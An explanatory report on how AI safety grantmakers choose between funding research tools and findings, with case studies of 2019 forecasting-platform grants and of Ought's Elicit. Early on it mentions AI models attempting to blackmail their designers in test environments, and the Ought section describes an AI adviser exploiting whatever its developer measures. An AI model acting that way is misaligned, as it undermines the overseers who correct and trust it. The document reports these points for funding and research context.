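# How grantmakers decide between funding AI safety tools and funding research results

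## Tools, findings and the funders who choose between them

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Philanthropy pays for much of it. *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess that donors had put less than $5 billion in total into the field by mid-2026. A few foundations and funds distribute most of this money. Some of their grants pay for research that ends in a result, and others pay for software, data or services that other people use in their own research. Both kinds of grant come out of the same budgets, and funders have only sometimes explained how they weigh one against the other.

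### Tools and findings

A finding is a research result that someone can state and cite, such as a measured behaviour of a model or a proof. For example, AI models have tried to blackmail their designers in artificial test environments. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, cites that finding in an appeal to other donors.

A tool is software, a dataset, a benchmark or a hosted service made for other people to use in research. One example is a program library that lets researchers inspect the numbers inside a language model as it generates text, though it yields no findings about models until someone runs it. Research infrastructure is a wider term that covers tools and the computing power, hosting and staff that keep them usable by many groups.

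Many projects produce both tools and findings. A benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, is a tool, but its builders normally publish it with the first scores, which are findings. Coefficient's appeal, for example, cites a survey in which experts and experienced forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months, leading models had reached some of those capabilities. The tests are tools that a laboratory can run again on its next model, while the scores and the experts' estimate are findings. It would have been hard to ask for that estimate without a test to define the capability.

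Software that a research group writes for itself is harder to classify. A team may build a program to run its own experiments, then publish the paper and put the code online the same week. The code becomes a tool only if someone documents it, fixes it and answers strangers' questions. The grant that paid for it will probably have "research" in its title, so anyone who counts tool grants by title will miss some of the money that went into tools.

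### Four funders and how they decide

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is far larger than the other funders whose reasoning is public. The table gives approximate sizes.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety only | about $400 million (estimate from publicly listed grants) | about $1 billion (expected) |
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | over $1 billion | about $2 billion (projection, September) |
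| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | $34.33 million recommended | $20–40 million (the fund's estimate) |
| Manifund, AI safety only | about $6 million (estimate) | about $6 million (estimate from the first half of the year) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | no recent payout report | about $3.7 million left at its closure in August |

The totals for all causes come from Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). An outside analysis, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money at 86 percent. The fund's 2026 range is only a rough guide to its AI funding, because it includes up to $12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, and because the fund's 2025 forecast of $10–20 million was well below what it ended up recommending.

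Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its program officers investigate proposals and write recommendations for senior staff to approve. They may ask for a different budget or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. They also look for people to start projects that nobody has proposed. Coefficient has put more effort into this search during its 2026 expansion, for example through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders.

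Coefficient's approval does not guarantee funding, because the money is not Coefficient's own. Good Ventures sometimes declines opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. Other donors, who supplied over $200 million in 2025, can then fund them. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient's research was always meant to serve these donors too.

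Coefficient has at times had very few people working on technical AI safety for a funder of its size. According to a hiring post, *New roles on my team* (2023), three staff members left in 2021, after which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, handled the bigger grants and Asya Bergal the smaller ones. The post's author started in late 2022 and was soon working full-time on emergency grants after another funder, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed. At such times, "Open Philanthropy's view" of a software project could be the view of one overworked person.

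The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made much smaller grants. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, counts more than 820 since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. The fund deliberately relied mostly on part-time managers who spent most of their week doing the kind of work they wanted to fund. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, argued in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that full-time grantmakers spend too little time around technical work and organisation-building to form deep views of their own. The part-time managers would probably have known which software their colleagues lacked, but they would also have had less time to check unfamiliar proposals. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF in August 2026, has full-time staff.

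Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives individuals called regrantors budgets of $100,000 or more to grant as they choose. Most regrantors are working researchers or heads of organisations. They typically give early projects $5,000 to $50,000, and the money can arrive within a week. Manifund asks them to look in their own networks for people the large funders have not noticed. An obscure piece of software can get funded if one regrantor is enthusiastic about it, because no committee has to agree.

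The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, using a procedure called the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"). Evaluators called recommenders read the applications and each draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. An algorithm then gives the recommenders turns, and on each turn it allocates some money wherever that recommender's curves are highest (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

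In a hypothetical case, two recommenders divide $400,000 between a software library and a study, in slices of $100,000. The first recommender scores the library's first slice at 10 and later slices at 2, and every slice for the study at 6. The second scores the study's first slice at 9 and later slices at 1, and every slice for the library at 4. On the first pass, the first recommender funds the library and the second funds the study. On the next pass, the first funds the study (6 against 2) and the second funds the library (4 against 1), so each project ends with $200,000. Alone, the first recommender would have given $300,000 to the study and $100,000 to the library, and the second would have done the reverse.

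Tallinn also draws curves for how much to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts. Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, in a main group of six and two specialised groups of three. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that PIBBSS, an AI safety research group, received a recommendation of $12,000 from the main group and $1,002,000 from the group concerned with freedom. Under this system, a project needs one strong backer far more than it needs general approval. Survival and Flourishing Fund appoints new recommenders for each round.

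Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, runs the S-Process for several donors at once. Much of the LTFF's remaining money is going through the platform's first round.

### The vocabulary of grant decisions

A request for proposals, or RFP, is a public call in which a funder describes the work it wants to pay for and how it will judge applications. An RFP shows the funder's preferences before any applicant can influence them. For example, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) lists 21 areas of technical research, with a star on the favourites and a dagger on topics that would face a high bar.

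The funding bar is the expected value per dollar below which a funder rejects a proposal. It depends on how much money is available and how strong the competing proposals are, so a rejected project is not necessarily bad. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its evaluators would have recommended if more of Tallinn's money had been available.

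Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. Lundin expects this pattern from the Transformative AI Fund, and Klemin lists the idea in a Coefficient newsletter as one of the concepts essential to Coefficient's grantmaking. A funder who gives this way can regard a tool that nobody adopted as an ordinary loss, so outsiders can learn little about the funder's judgement from one such failure.

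Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. If another donor would have paid anyway, the impact of the first donor's grant is small, however useful the project. Manifund's advice to look where the large funders have not is an attempt to increase counterfactual impact. The estimate also depends on whether one imagines removing a single grant or all philanthropy. Smith asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, whether AI safety infrastructure such as the research group Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, and Berger answered that it clearly would not. He may well be right, but his answer does not show what any single grant changed.

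Berger went on to call this infrastructure a set of "public goods". In economics, a public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Free software fits this definition closely, but computing power does not, because two teams cannot use the same hour on the same chip. Berger was talking mainly about organisations and technical expertise, which fit only in part, because everyone can use what an expert publishes, but the time an expert spends on one project is not available for another.

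Work is legible when an outsider can understand and assess it without special knowledge or personal trust. A paper with a striking result is usually legible, but a software library that saves thirty researchers an afternoon a week may go almost unnoticed by anyone who does not write that kind of code. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender several times, tells donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* to follow their own judgement where they know of better places to give, especially "if they're illegible or obscure".

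### What the public record contains

A grant writeup is a funder's published explanation of why it made a grant. The LTFF published the longest ones in 2019, when individual managers explained their reasoning in several paragraphs and sometimes several pages. The fund's reports still had named authors two years later, when *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covered 18 grants worth $982,469. The fund later stopped publishing payout reports, although a database of its grants stayed online. Lundin has promised that the successor fund will publish quarterly reports with sample explanations, starting before the end of 2026.

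Most other entries are a line long. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a title, recipient, amount and date. One entry records $37,000 to the biosecurity group SecureBio for "AI Benchmark Improvements". The title shows that the grant funded a tool, but not who wanted the improvements or what else the money might have bought. The SFF's announcement gives even less detail about purpose, since nearly every entry is marked "General support". Manifund is the exception among the four, with public project pages where regrantors explain their grants in comment threads and applicants and critics can reply. Manifund also runs *Trace*, a database that gathers AI safety grants from public sources. It makes totals easier to find, but funders' reasons are often unpublished and their refusals rarely appear anywhere.

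A writeup is good evidence of the reasons its author was willing to give, but weaker evidence of what decided the grant, since the author wrote it for an audience and usually favoured the grant. When the only record is a one-line entry, any reason is an inference. For example, the SFF recommended $750,000 for Metaculus, a forecasting website that counts as a tool because it is a hosted service. The recommenders may have valued the site as a tool for other people's research, but they may equally have liked the team or wanted the forecasts themselves. There may be no single reason for the amount, because the S-Process calculates it from many people's curves. Mowshowitz adds that recommenders didn't have time to investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb.

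Missing grants are easier to misinterpret. Nobody may have applied, a program officer may have run out of time, or Good Ventures may have declined a project that Coefficient's staff admired. Parikh says that at the LTFF, grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund, and that over time this shaped what Parikh was willing to consider. A salary for an independent programmer to maintain free software would be a grant to an individual. Some grants were made but don't appear publicly, because funders keep sensitive ones private.

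The funders also overlap in people and money. Bergal chaired the LTFF in 2021 and handled Open Philanthropy's smaller technical grants in the same period. Habryka helped design the S-Process, managed LTFF grants and now runs Lightcone Commons, whose first round draws on both Tallinn and Moskovitz. The LTFF's July 2021 report records $675,000 from Tallinn through the SFF. When two of these funders back the same software, the second grant may reflect the same person's opinion as the first.

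## The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grants for forecasting and note-taking software

Of the four funders, the Long-Term Future Fund has published the fullest reasoning about tools, in its explanations of four grants from 2019. Three paid for forecasting platforms, websites where people estimate the odds of future events and later see how accurate they were. Fund manager Oliver Habryka explained these in the fund's *April 2019* (2019). The fourth went to a company with a note-taking app, and another manager, Alex Zhu, explained it in the fund's *August 2019* (2019).

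All four were general research tools rather than software for training, testing or inspecting AI models. The fund hoped the tools would improve the reasoning of people who study AI and other existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster).

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (applicant: Anthony Aguirre) | $70,000 of $150,000 requested | Expand an existing forecasting platform |
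| Ozzie Gooen | $70,000 | Hire an engineer for Foretold, a new forecasting platform |
| Jacob L. | $27,000 | Cover living and travel costs while building a forecasting platform for existential-risk researchers |
| Roam Research | $10,000 | Run a small company that makes a note-taking app |

The forecasting grants totaled $167,000, or 19 percent of the April round. In the same round, the fund gave $90,000 to three independent researchers whose theoretical work few outsiders could assess, and $50,000 to Ought, a research nonprofit that later turned to making a product.

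Like most writeups, these were written by the grants' advocates, but Habryka was frank about his reasons. He said that some of his grants had easier, more defensible arguments, but that he was giving the ones that had actually persuaded him. He was also short of time. He hoped to write a general essay on forecasting platforms later, and meanwhile referred readers of the other forecasting entries to his seven bullet points about Gooen, which contain most of the published case for spending $167,000.

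### The case for forecasting platforms

Habryka started from the view that people who want to improve the long-term future don't know what counts as progress or which specific problems need solving, though they can see many technical and conceptual obstacles. A funder in that position has trouble commissioning findings because it can't specify which questions it wants answered.

He also thought that intellectual progress requires a way for many people to work on problems together and record how far they have got. Online platforms can provide this, and he suspected that there were many easy improvements to be made in their design. That was why he had chosen to work on LessWrong, a discussion site, and two related forums. He did not estimate what a better platform would cost, but easy improvements should be cheap, and the size of the grants is consistent with that, since Gooen's paid for one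 engineer.

So far the argument would support a wiki or a discussion forum as readily as a forecasting site. To argue for forecasting in particular, Habryka cited work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Robin Hanson. Tetlock had shown, in Habryka's summary, that a simple prediction platform could outperform major government institutions such as the CIA. Hanson had described how prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast, could help with a number of problems.

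This step is shaky because Tetlock's forecasters answered questions precise enough for everyone to agree later on who was right, whereas Habryka had started from the premise that people working on the long-term future had not yet worked out which questions to ask. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, which describes a later experiment on Foretold, similarly warned that the questions easiest to express in numbers might tend to be the less important ones.

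Aguirre's and Gooen's plans both offered a partial answer. Aguirre wanted Metaculus users to link questions, for example by marking that one event could happen only if another did, so that new information about one question would also inform the questions linked to it. A group could then break a vague question about the future of AI into forecastable questions and keep track of how they were related. Gooen's application included a second project, Ken, which would let organisations keep private structured databases similar to Wikidata. Ken fits Habryka's premise about recording progress better than a forecasting site does, but Habryka didn't discuss it.

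### The fear that nobody would use them

Habryka's biggest concern about Gooen's platform and others like it was that it is very hard to get people to use them. One precedent was PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions. Matt Fallshaw's team at the software company Trike Apps built it and then struggled to find users. Another was Guesstimate, a spreadsheet Gooen had built in which every cell holds a range of possible values with probabilities attached. Habryka thought it was well executed, but it had few users, and potential customers in industry showed little interest.

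A forecasting platform is especially vulnerable to this problem because it works by combining many people's estimates, whereas a researcher working alone can get full value from a spreadsheet. The platform's first few visitors find little there and may leave before others arrive.

Habryka answered that many projects would fail and many experiments would never gain traction before someone built a good platform, so the shortage of users on some existing sites should not count too heavily against the next one. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting programme, seemed to consistently have many people making predictions, so success was possible. Gooen had also been publishing his thinking, which other people could build on even if Foretold failed.

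This is hits-based giving applied to software, and it is a sound policy for a whole portfolio. A short run of failures is weak evidence about the success rate. If one forecasting platform in ten succeeds, a funder who backs four will see all four fail about 66 percent of the time. If one in a hundred succeeds, that rises to about 96 percent. Four failures therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1. But the same arithmetic makes it hard to know when to stop, and Habryka didn't suggest how many failures would change his mind. His reply also gives no reason to choose one platform over another, since any competent applicant could appeal to it.

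The Good Judgment Project was also an awkward example, because a popular platform shows that willing forecasters exist but also takes up their time. In the Metaculus entry, Habryka treated the project as a rival with far more resources and people, and worried that Metaculus was suffering from the competition. The fund added to this competition by backing three projects at once. When Gooen announced a semi-public test version of Foretold that October, in *Introducing Foretold.io* (2019), a commenter asked how it would differ from Metaculus.

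### What the fund relied on instead of proof of impact

The writeups don't mention any decision that changed because of a forecasting platform. Metaculus had evidence of activity, with about 10,000 registered users having made over 120,000 predictions (roughly twelve each) on more than 1,000 questions. Gooen planned to track user activity and LessWrong upvotes at first, and to set up proper evaluations later. With so little evidence, the managers mostly assessed the applicants themselves.

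Habryka wanted Metaculus to have a "core champion", someone with the resources to work only on the project. Aguirre didn't seem able to do that, and nobody else was working on it full-time. Habryka liked the team, which had been quick to help existential-risk organisations with questions and software, but he expected the platform to struggle without a champion. He recommended less than half of the requested amount and hoped Metaculus would use it to hire one, ideally someone who could program or design interfaces, though he left the team free to spend it otherwise. If Metaculus found a competent champion, he could imagine strongly recommending the full sum. He said he hadn't investigated the team thoroughly.

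The criterion suits software especially well. A website needs someone to repair it, answer its users and decide what to build next for as long as it runs, while a researcher can finish a paper and move on. Outsiders can also check later whether a project found its champion, which they can't do for most of the reasons in these writeups.

Habryka thought Gooen's earlier project, Guesstimate, was really innovative and of very high quality, and he had come to trust Gooen's judgement about such tools through frequent conversations. But Guesstimate was also one of the two warnings about adoption. It showed that Gooen could build a good product but didn't settle the main worry, which was whether he could find users for one. Gooen's best answer was that people at several organisations wanted to use Foretold once it had certain features.

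Habryka didn't assess Jacob L.'s project in detail himself because the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had already investigated it. He did know Jacob's essays and had seen him help run a conference competently. Jacob had already received a half-time salary from a programme called EA Grants and project expenses from BERI, and had left a master's degree to work on the platform full-time. He came to the LTFF only because of logistical problems with other grantmakers. Relying on earlier investigations saves time on a $27,000 grant, but it means that the LTFF's support was hardly an independent assessment of the platform.

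Roam automates the Zettelkasten method, in which a writer keeps notes on index cards and builds drafts from them. Zhu's case for the app drew on personal experience with a simpler one, Workflowy. Zhu predicted that an experienced user would gain at least as much by switching to Roam as they had gained by adopting Workflowy. Zhu also cited a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, who claimed that the Zettelkasten method had doubled his productivity.

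Zhu initially doubted that Roam would ever have active users. The app's recent progress and a year of conversations with its chief executive, Conor White-Sullivan, changed Zhu's mind. Zhu switched from Workflowy to Roam only after deciding to recommend the grant, so the switch was an early check on the decision. It is decent evidence, though it reflects one person's experience of a friend's product. Zhu belonged to the group the tool was supposed to help, and a manager can test a note-taking app far more easily than a theory of AI safety.

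Zhu disclosed the friendship and that the two had once been housemates for a few months. In the same report, Zhu recommended a grant to Stag Lynn, Zhu's housemate at the time, and added comments from Habryka to compensate for the conflict of interest. The Roam entry has no such second opinion. Habryka declared no conflict over the forecasting grants, although he built online platforms himself and often talked with Gooen. In April he did declare one over a researcher who lived in his group house, and gave it as a reason for hesitating.

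The managers also had fewer options than the writeups alone might suggest. Habryka explained in August that he could mostly pick only from the people who had applied. He could think of projects he would have preferred to the ones he was funding, and he often backed an applicant because hardly anyone else was attempting that kind of work. The forecasting grants are therefore better evidence that he wanted forecasting platforms to exist than that he admired these three.

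### How the tools fared

In the only outside evaluation of the April round, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched for public traces of 23 grants from that round and the one before. Eleven had gone at least as well as expected, six had fallen short, and six had left too little information to judge. Grantees with experience of the work they proposed seemed to have done much better, which supports Habryka's attention to past products. But the evaluation is less useful than it could be because Sempere kept most individual verdicts private and left out five grants over perceived conflicts of interest. Foretold may well be among the five, since Gooen had suggested the evaluation and Sempere worked for Gooen's organisation for a few years.

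Roam soon had plenty of users. Built In's *Roam Is a Note-Taking Tool, and a Dream of a Better Self* reported in 2020 that investors had put in $9 million at a valuation of $200 million, about 25 times the median for a company at that stage. Zhu was right to replace early doubts with optimism, at least about adoption. There is weak evidence that the enthusiasm may not have lasted. In *The Fall of Roam*, an essay discussed on a Mac forum, a former daily user admitted to rarely opening the app and suspected that others had drifted away too. There seems to be no published evidence on whether existential-risk researchers did better work because of Roam. Since investors were so eager within about a year, $10,000 from a charity probably made little difference unless it arrived when the company was very short of cash.

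Jacob L. (Lagerros) ended up making both public aids for forecasters and a platform, Metaculus AI, which was a separate Metaculus site for predictions useful to organisations working on AI safety and policy. According to Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, the platform came with a dictionary of AI terms, a council of experts to settle questions that need technical judgement, and an open database of 76 questions about AI progress. The dictionary defines, for example, when a job counts as automatable, so that forecasters who disagree are answering the same question. This was useful work on the weakest part of Habryka's argument, the step from vague concerns to questions that a crowd can forecast.

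In *Technical AI Forecasting Dictionary*, Lagerros and Goldhaber made the dictionary free for any project to use. They named BERI as its funder and didn't mention the LTFF, whose money had paid for food, board and travel. Lagerros later left forecasting. According to Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor, he co-founded Lightcone, the organisation that Habryka runs, and in 2025 started a company that makes software and hardware for AI data centres.

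Foretold yielded at least one finding. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which forecasters predicted what a researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about claims on the history of the industrial revolution. She then checked a random sample of the claims. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would check, so they had reason to forecast all of them honestly. In principle, a few hours of her time could keep a very large number of forecasts honest.

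The experimenters measured value as the reduction in uncertainty, weighted by the importance of each question. They then divided the forecasters' value, as a share of Van Nostrand's, by their cost, as a share of hers. For example, forecasters who cost half as much as Van Nostrand and removed 36 percent as much uncertainty would have a ratio of 0.72. The actual ratio was about 0.72 to 0.73 for forecasters from the experimenters' own networks, and negative for paid crowdworkers, who tended to be less accurate than Van Nostrand's initial guesses.

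A dollar spent on the better group bought less than a dollar spent on Van Nostrand, so the method would be worthwhile only where her time, rather than money, was the limiting factor. The sample was small, and she saw some of the forecasters' comments before reaching her own conclusions, which may have biased her towards their views. The experimenters also found the set-up hard to explain to participants and potential clients, which was a separate obstacle to adoption.

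Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019 to develop Foretold and other software. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) announced that QURI would stop building new tools, that Foretold hadn't worked for some time and that he was leaving for Google DeepMind. Habryka's fear was therefore justified in Foretold's case. The platform had in Gooen the kind of dedicated builder that Metaculus lacked, but that was evidently not enough to keep it running.

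Guesstimate, which Habryka had cited as an earlier example of a well-made product that faltered, outlived it. Gooen wrote that researchers still use Guesstimate and that QURI has enough money to maintain its main apps for at least four years. Guesstimate's low user numbers in 2019 were a poor guide to whether it would still be helping researchers seven years later. It probably lasted partly because the spreadsheet is cheap to run and doesn't need many users. Gooen had decided against turning such tools into a business, partly because the market was small and partly because he expected that pursuing customers would mean doing less for researchers.

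Metaculus did best of the three forecasting projects. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Habryka quoted his earlier worries and withdrew most of them. As far as he knew, Metaculus now had a full-time champion, Tamay Besiroglu. Habryka had also used the site more and thought it had significant advantages over the Good Judgment Project, because users could enter whole probability distributions and the staff chose questions that mattered to him. He recommended another $65,000, which brought the total to $135,000, or $15,000 less than the original request.

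His conditional promise therefore held up fairly well. His prediction that Metaculus would struggle without a champion was never tested, because Metaculus soon had one. He did not say whether the first grant had paid for Besiroglu, so the LTFF's part in that hire is unclear.

Open Philanthropy later gave Metaculus far more than the LTFF had. It lists five grants worth $11.9 million in total, almost ninety times the LTFF's amount. It said the largest, of $5.5 million, was meant to give it, its grantees and others better tools for planning in areas such as extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Its first support dates from July 2019, only months after the LTFF's first grant, so Metaculus might well have survived without the LTFF's money. Metaculus became a public benefit corporation in 2022, which wrote a public purpose into its charter, and later rewrote its platform and published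 the code. The LTFF had funded the site as a general research tool, but in February 2026 it also began hosting an AI benchmark, FutureEval, which compares the forecasting ability of AI models.

Metaculus' growth eases the worry about users but doesn't settle whether forecasts improve decisions, which people still disagreed about in 2026. Coefficient Giving has said that it uses forecasts in its own work, but in February 2026 it updated a request for proposals on AI and forecasting to announce that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Gooen, who had found it hard to raise even modest sums, gave the closure as one reason this kind of software now has few funders. Marcus, who had kept a critical post about forecasting in draft for three years, was happy to see the fund close but still expected Coefficient to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

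## Ought and Elicit: a research programme that became a product

The April 2019 round that paid for three forecasting platforms also included $50,000 for Ought, a nonprofit that aimed to use machine learning to help people think. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, was a former Stanford researcher. Ought began with experiments on how people reason together and later built Elicit, an assistant for reading research literature. By February 2024, Ought had received about $14.6 million in contributions, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*.

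### Splitting a question into pieces

Ought wanted to know when a group of people can answer a hard question if each of them sees only a small piece of it. It called this approach factored cognition. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from August 2022, staff gave the example of checking whether a medical trial was double-blind, so that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. One could ask about the patients and the researchers separately, then split each question into narrower ones about single paragraphs, such as whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. A person or a small language model can answer that without reading the rest of the paper, and someone else can combine the answers.

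This matters for AI safety because people will struggle to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for them to check. If they can check it in small pieces, they may be able to keep correcting a system that is more capable than they are. The approach fails if important questions don't split this way. Experiments with human participants could test this before AI systems were good enough to take part.

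### The funders' reasons

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Ought, of $525,000, in May 2018. *Ought — General Support (2018)* says that Open Philanthropy considered this kind of research important and neglected, and that Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and change his plans. There were also small signs that Ought was well run, such as a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator. Finally, Open Philanthropy trusted the judgement of Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, who was excited about the work.

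Christiano had developed much of the theory Ought was testing, and he gave Ought his own money alongside the grant. Tax filings also list him as a board member, a role Open Philanthropy's page doesn't mention. Few people were better placed to assess the research, but his enthusiasm was hardly independent evidence that it would succeed.

Open Philanthropy listed no reservations and recorded no numerical predictions, though it didn't expect many academic publications and would treat any as a bonus. Daniel Dewey, the program officer responsible, planned to phone Stuhlmüller once a year with another adviser and review whatever Ought had published. They would ask about hiring, research, software and testing, whether other researchers were building on the work, and any significant changes of plan. Dewey expected to lean strongly towards renewal if the research impressed Open Philanthropy and its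 advisers, and considered other measures of success less important for the time being. So Ought didn't need users to keep its funding, although it planned to spend part of the grant on a web developer.

Open Philanthropy gave another $1 million in November 2019 and $1,593,333 in January 2020. A committee set the 2020 amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* refers to earlier writeups for the pros and cons, but the 2018 page lists only pros and the 2019 page is a few lines long. Neither renewal page reports what Dewey learned from the annual calls.

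The Long-Term Future Fund explained its $50,000 grant to Ought in just one paragraph. Matt Wage, the fund manager who wrote it, called Ought's approach interesting and worth trying, and its team strong. The fund had made a smaller grant in the previous round, and Longterm Wiki's *Aiming to implement AI alignment concepts in real-world applications* records the amount as $10,000. The fund kept that grant small because it thought Ought was short of good hires rather than money. It made the grant partly to show what kind of organisation it was likely to support in future.

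By April 2019 the fund also wanted to help Ought diversify its funding, almost all of which came from two sources. But the fund's $50,000 was only about 4 percent of what Ought spent over the following year. The next February, Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in new donations, 92 percent of which came from Open Philanthropy and Christiano.

The FTX Future Fund made the largest grant, $5 million specifically for Elicit, in May 2022, months before the fund collapsed. One of its regrantors recommended the grant, but Future Fund (2022) doesn't name them. The only reason it gives is that the work contributed to research on reducing alignment risk (the risk that AI systems pursue goals people didn't intend) by extending human supervision.

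The fund's staff screened regrants mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. They thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantors, but didn't say whether the Elicit grant was one of them. As a result, the public knows least about the reasons for this grant, which was the one most clearly for a tool and made up 16 percent of all the money regranted by mid-June.

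### What the experiments found

Ought published its main experiment as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), in the same month as Open Philanthropy's third grant. In the experiment, an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using smaller claims backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it.

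Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. For example, a judge might see a smaller claim and its quotations, but not the main claim or the review. The experimenters accepted the main claim only if the judges' combined estimates for every step were above a cut-off. They also tried a simpler version in which quotations supported the main claim directly, and one with no evidence.

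| Evidence available | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Quotations only | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are flattering because the experimenters chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. They picked cut-offs to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 percent of acceptances correct. Even judges with no evidence reached 55 percent this way, and with a different cut-off, judges who saw the full arguments did no better than that. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle. Ought most needed to know whether splitting an argument further makes it easier to judge, but the difference between 65 and 69 percent is too small to tell.

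One mistake shows why splitting is hard. The false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations described them as "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review suggested they were older (one was a college graduate), but these clues were scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. Ought thought that larger arguments and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, and hoped eventually to test claims about whole collections of books.

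In a second experiment, people took turns on a mathematical programming problem, each working for a few minutes and leaving notes for the next person. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans wrote it up in July 2020 as *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. One participant reported that the notes were mostly useless and that people tended to succeed when they ignored them and solved the whole problem alone.

Ought's *Updates* lists no larger version of the film-review experiment. Evans (2020) announced the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups, but nobody replied. Ought had spent about $1.8 million by the end of February 2020. In return, its funders had an exploratory study that left the main question open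 and a public dataset of 2,722 judgements that other researchers could reuse.

### The move to a product

Ought next turned to forecasting and built Ergo, a free software library for combining people's forecasts with those of statistical models. It soon concluded that a lack of good research and reasoning held back many forecasts more than poor software did. This conclusion directly challenges the case for the forecasting platforms that the Long-Term Future Fund had backed in 2019. Ought stopped developing Ergo and built Elicit to help with research.

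Elicit finds papers on a question, summarises them and extracts details, using language models for each small task. Ought argued that this was still alignment research. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) compares two ways to train an AI business adviser. A developer can reward the adviser for decisions that turn out to be profitable, or train it to imitate decisions that a careful human supervisor approves beforehand. The first method may teach the adviser to exploit whatever the developer measures. The second keeps the adviser's reasoning in steps that people can inspect, but only works if complex tasks can be split into such steps.

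In the August 2022 session, staff gave several reasons for pursuing this through a product. They needed people who cared about good reasoning and had real problems to apply it to. They also liked building things and got faster feedback that way. They hoped that if Elicit worked well enough, other developers would copy its design out of self-interest, even if those developers didn't care about safety.

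None of Ought's funders had to approve the change. Open Philanthropy's and the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were for general support, which a charity can spend as it sees fit, and Open Philanthropy had counted Stuhlmüller's flexibility in his favour. The change was also partly foreseeable. Ought had told Open Philanthropy in 2018 that it expected to focus more on applications, depending on its research results, and by 2020 it was calling itself a "research-product hybrid". A funder who wants findings but gives unrestricted money to an organisation like this takes a real risk of getting a tool instead.

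### From charity to company

Elicit grew from about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 to about 10,000 by August. Ought's spending doubled to $3.1 million in the year to February 2023, most of it presumably on Elicit. At first Ought had no firm plan for covering these costs. It pointed out in 2022 that a nonprofit had no obligation to make a commercially successful product, and it experimented with asking users for donations. It also considered selling research organisations a version they could run on their own documents.

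In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, the legal form Metaculus had adopted the year before. Most of Ought's staff moved to the new company. According to Ought (2023), three board members with no conflicts of interest in the new company (Christiano, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt) made the decision with legal advice and an independent valuation. Ought received a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors. Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding and more than 200,000 monthly users.

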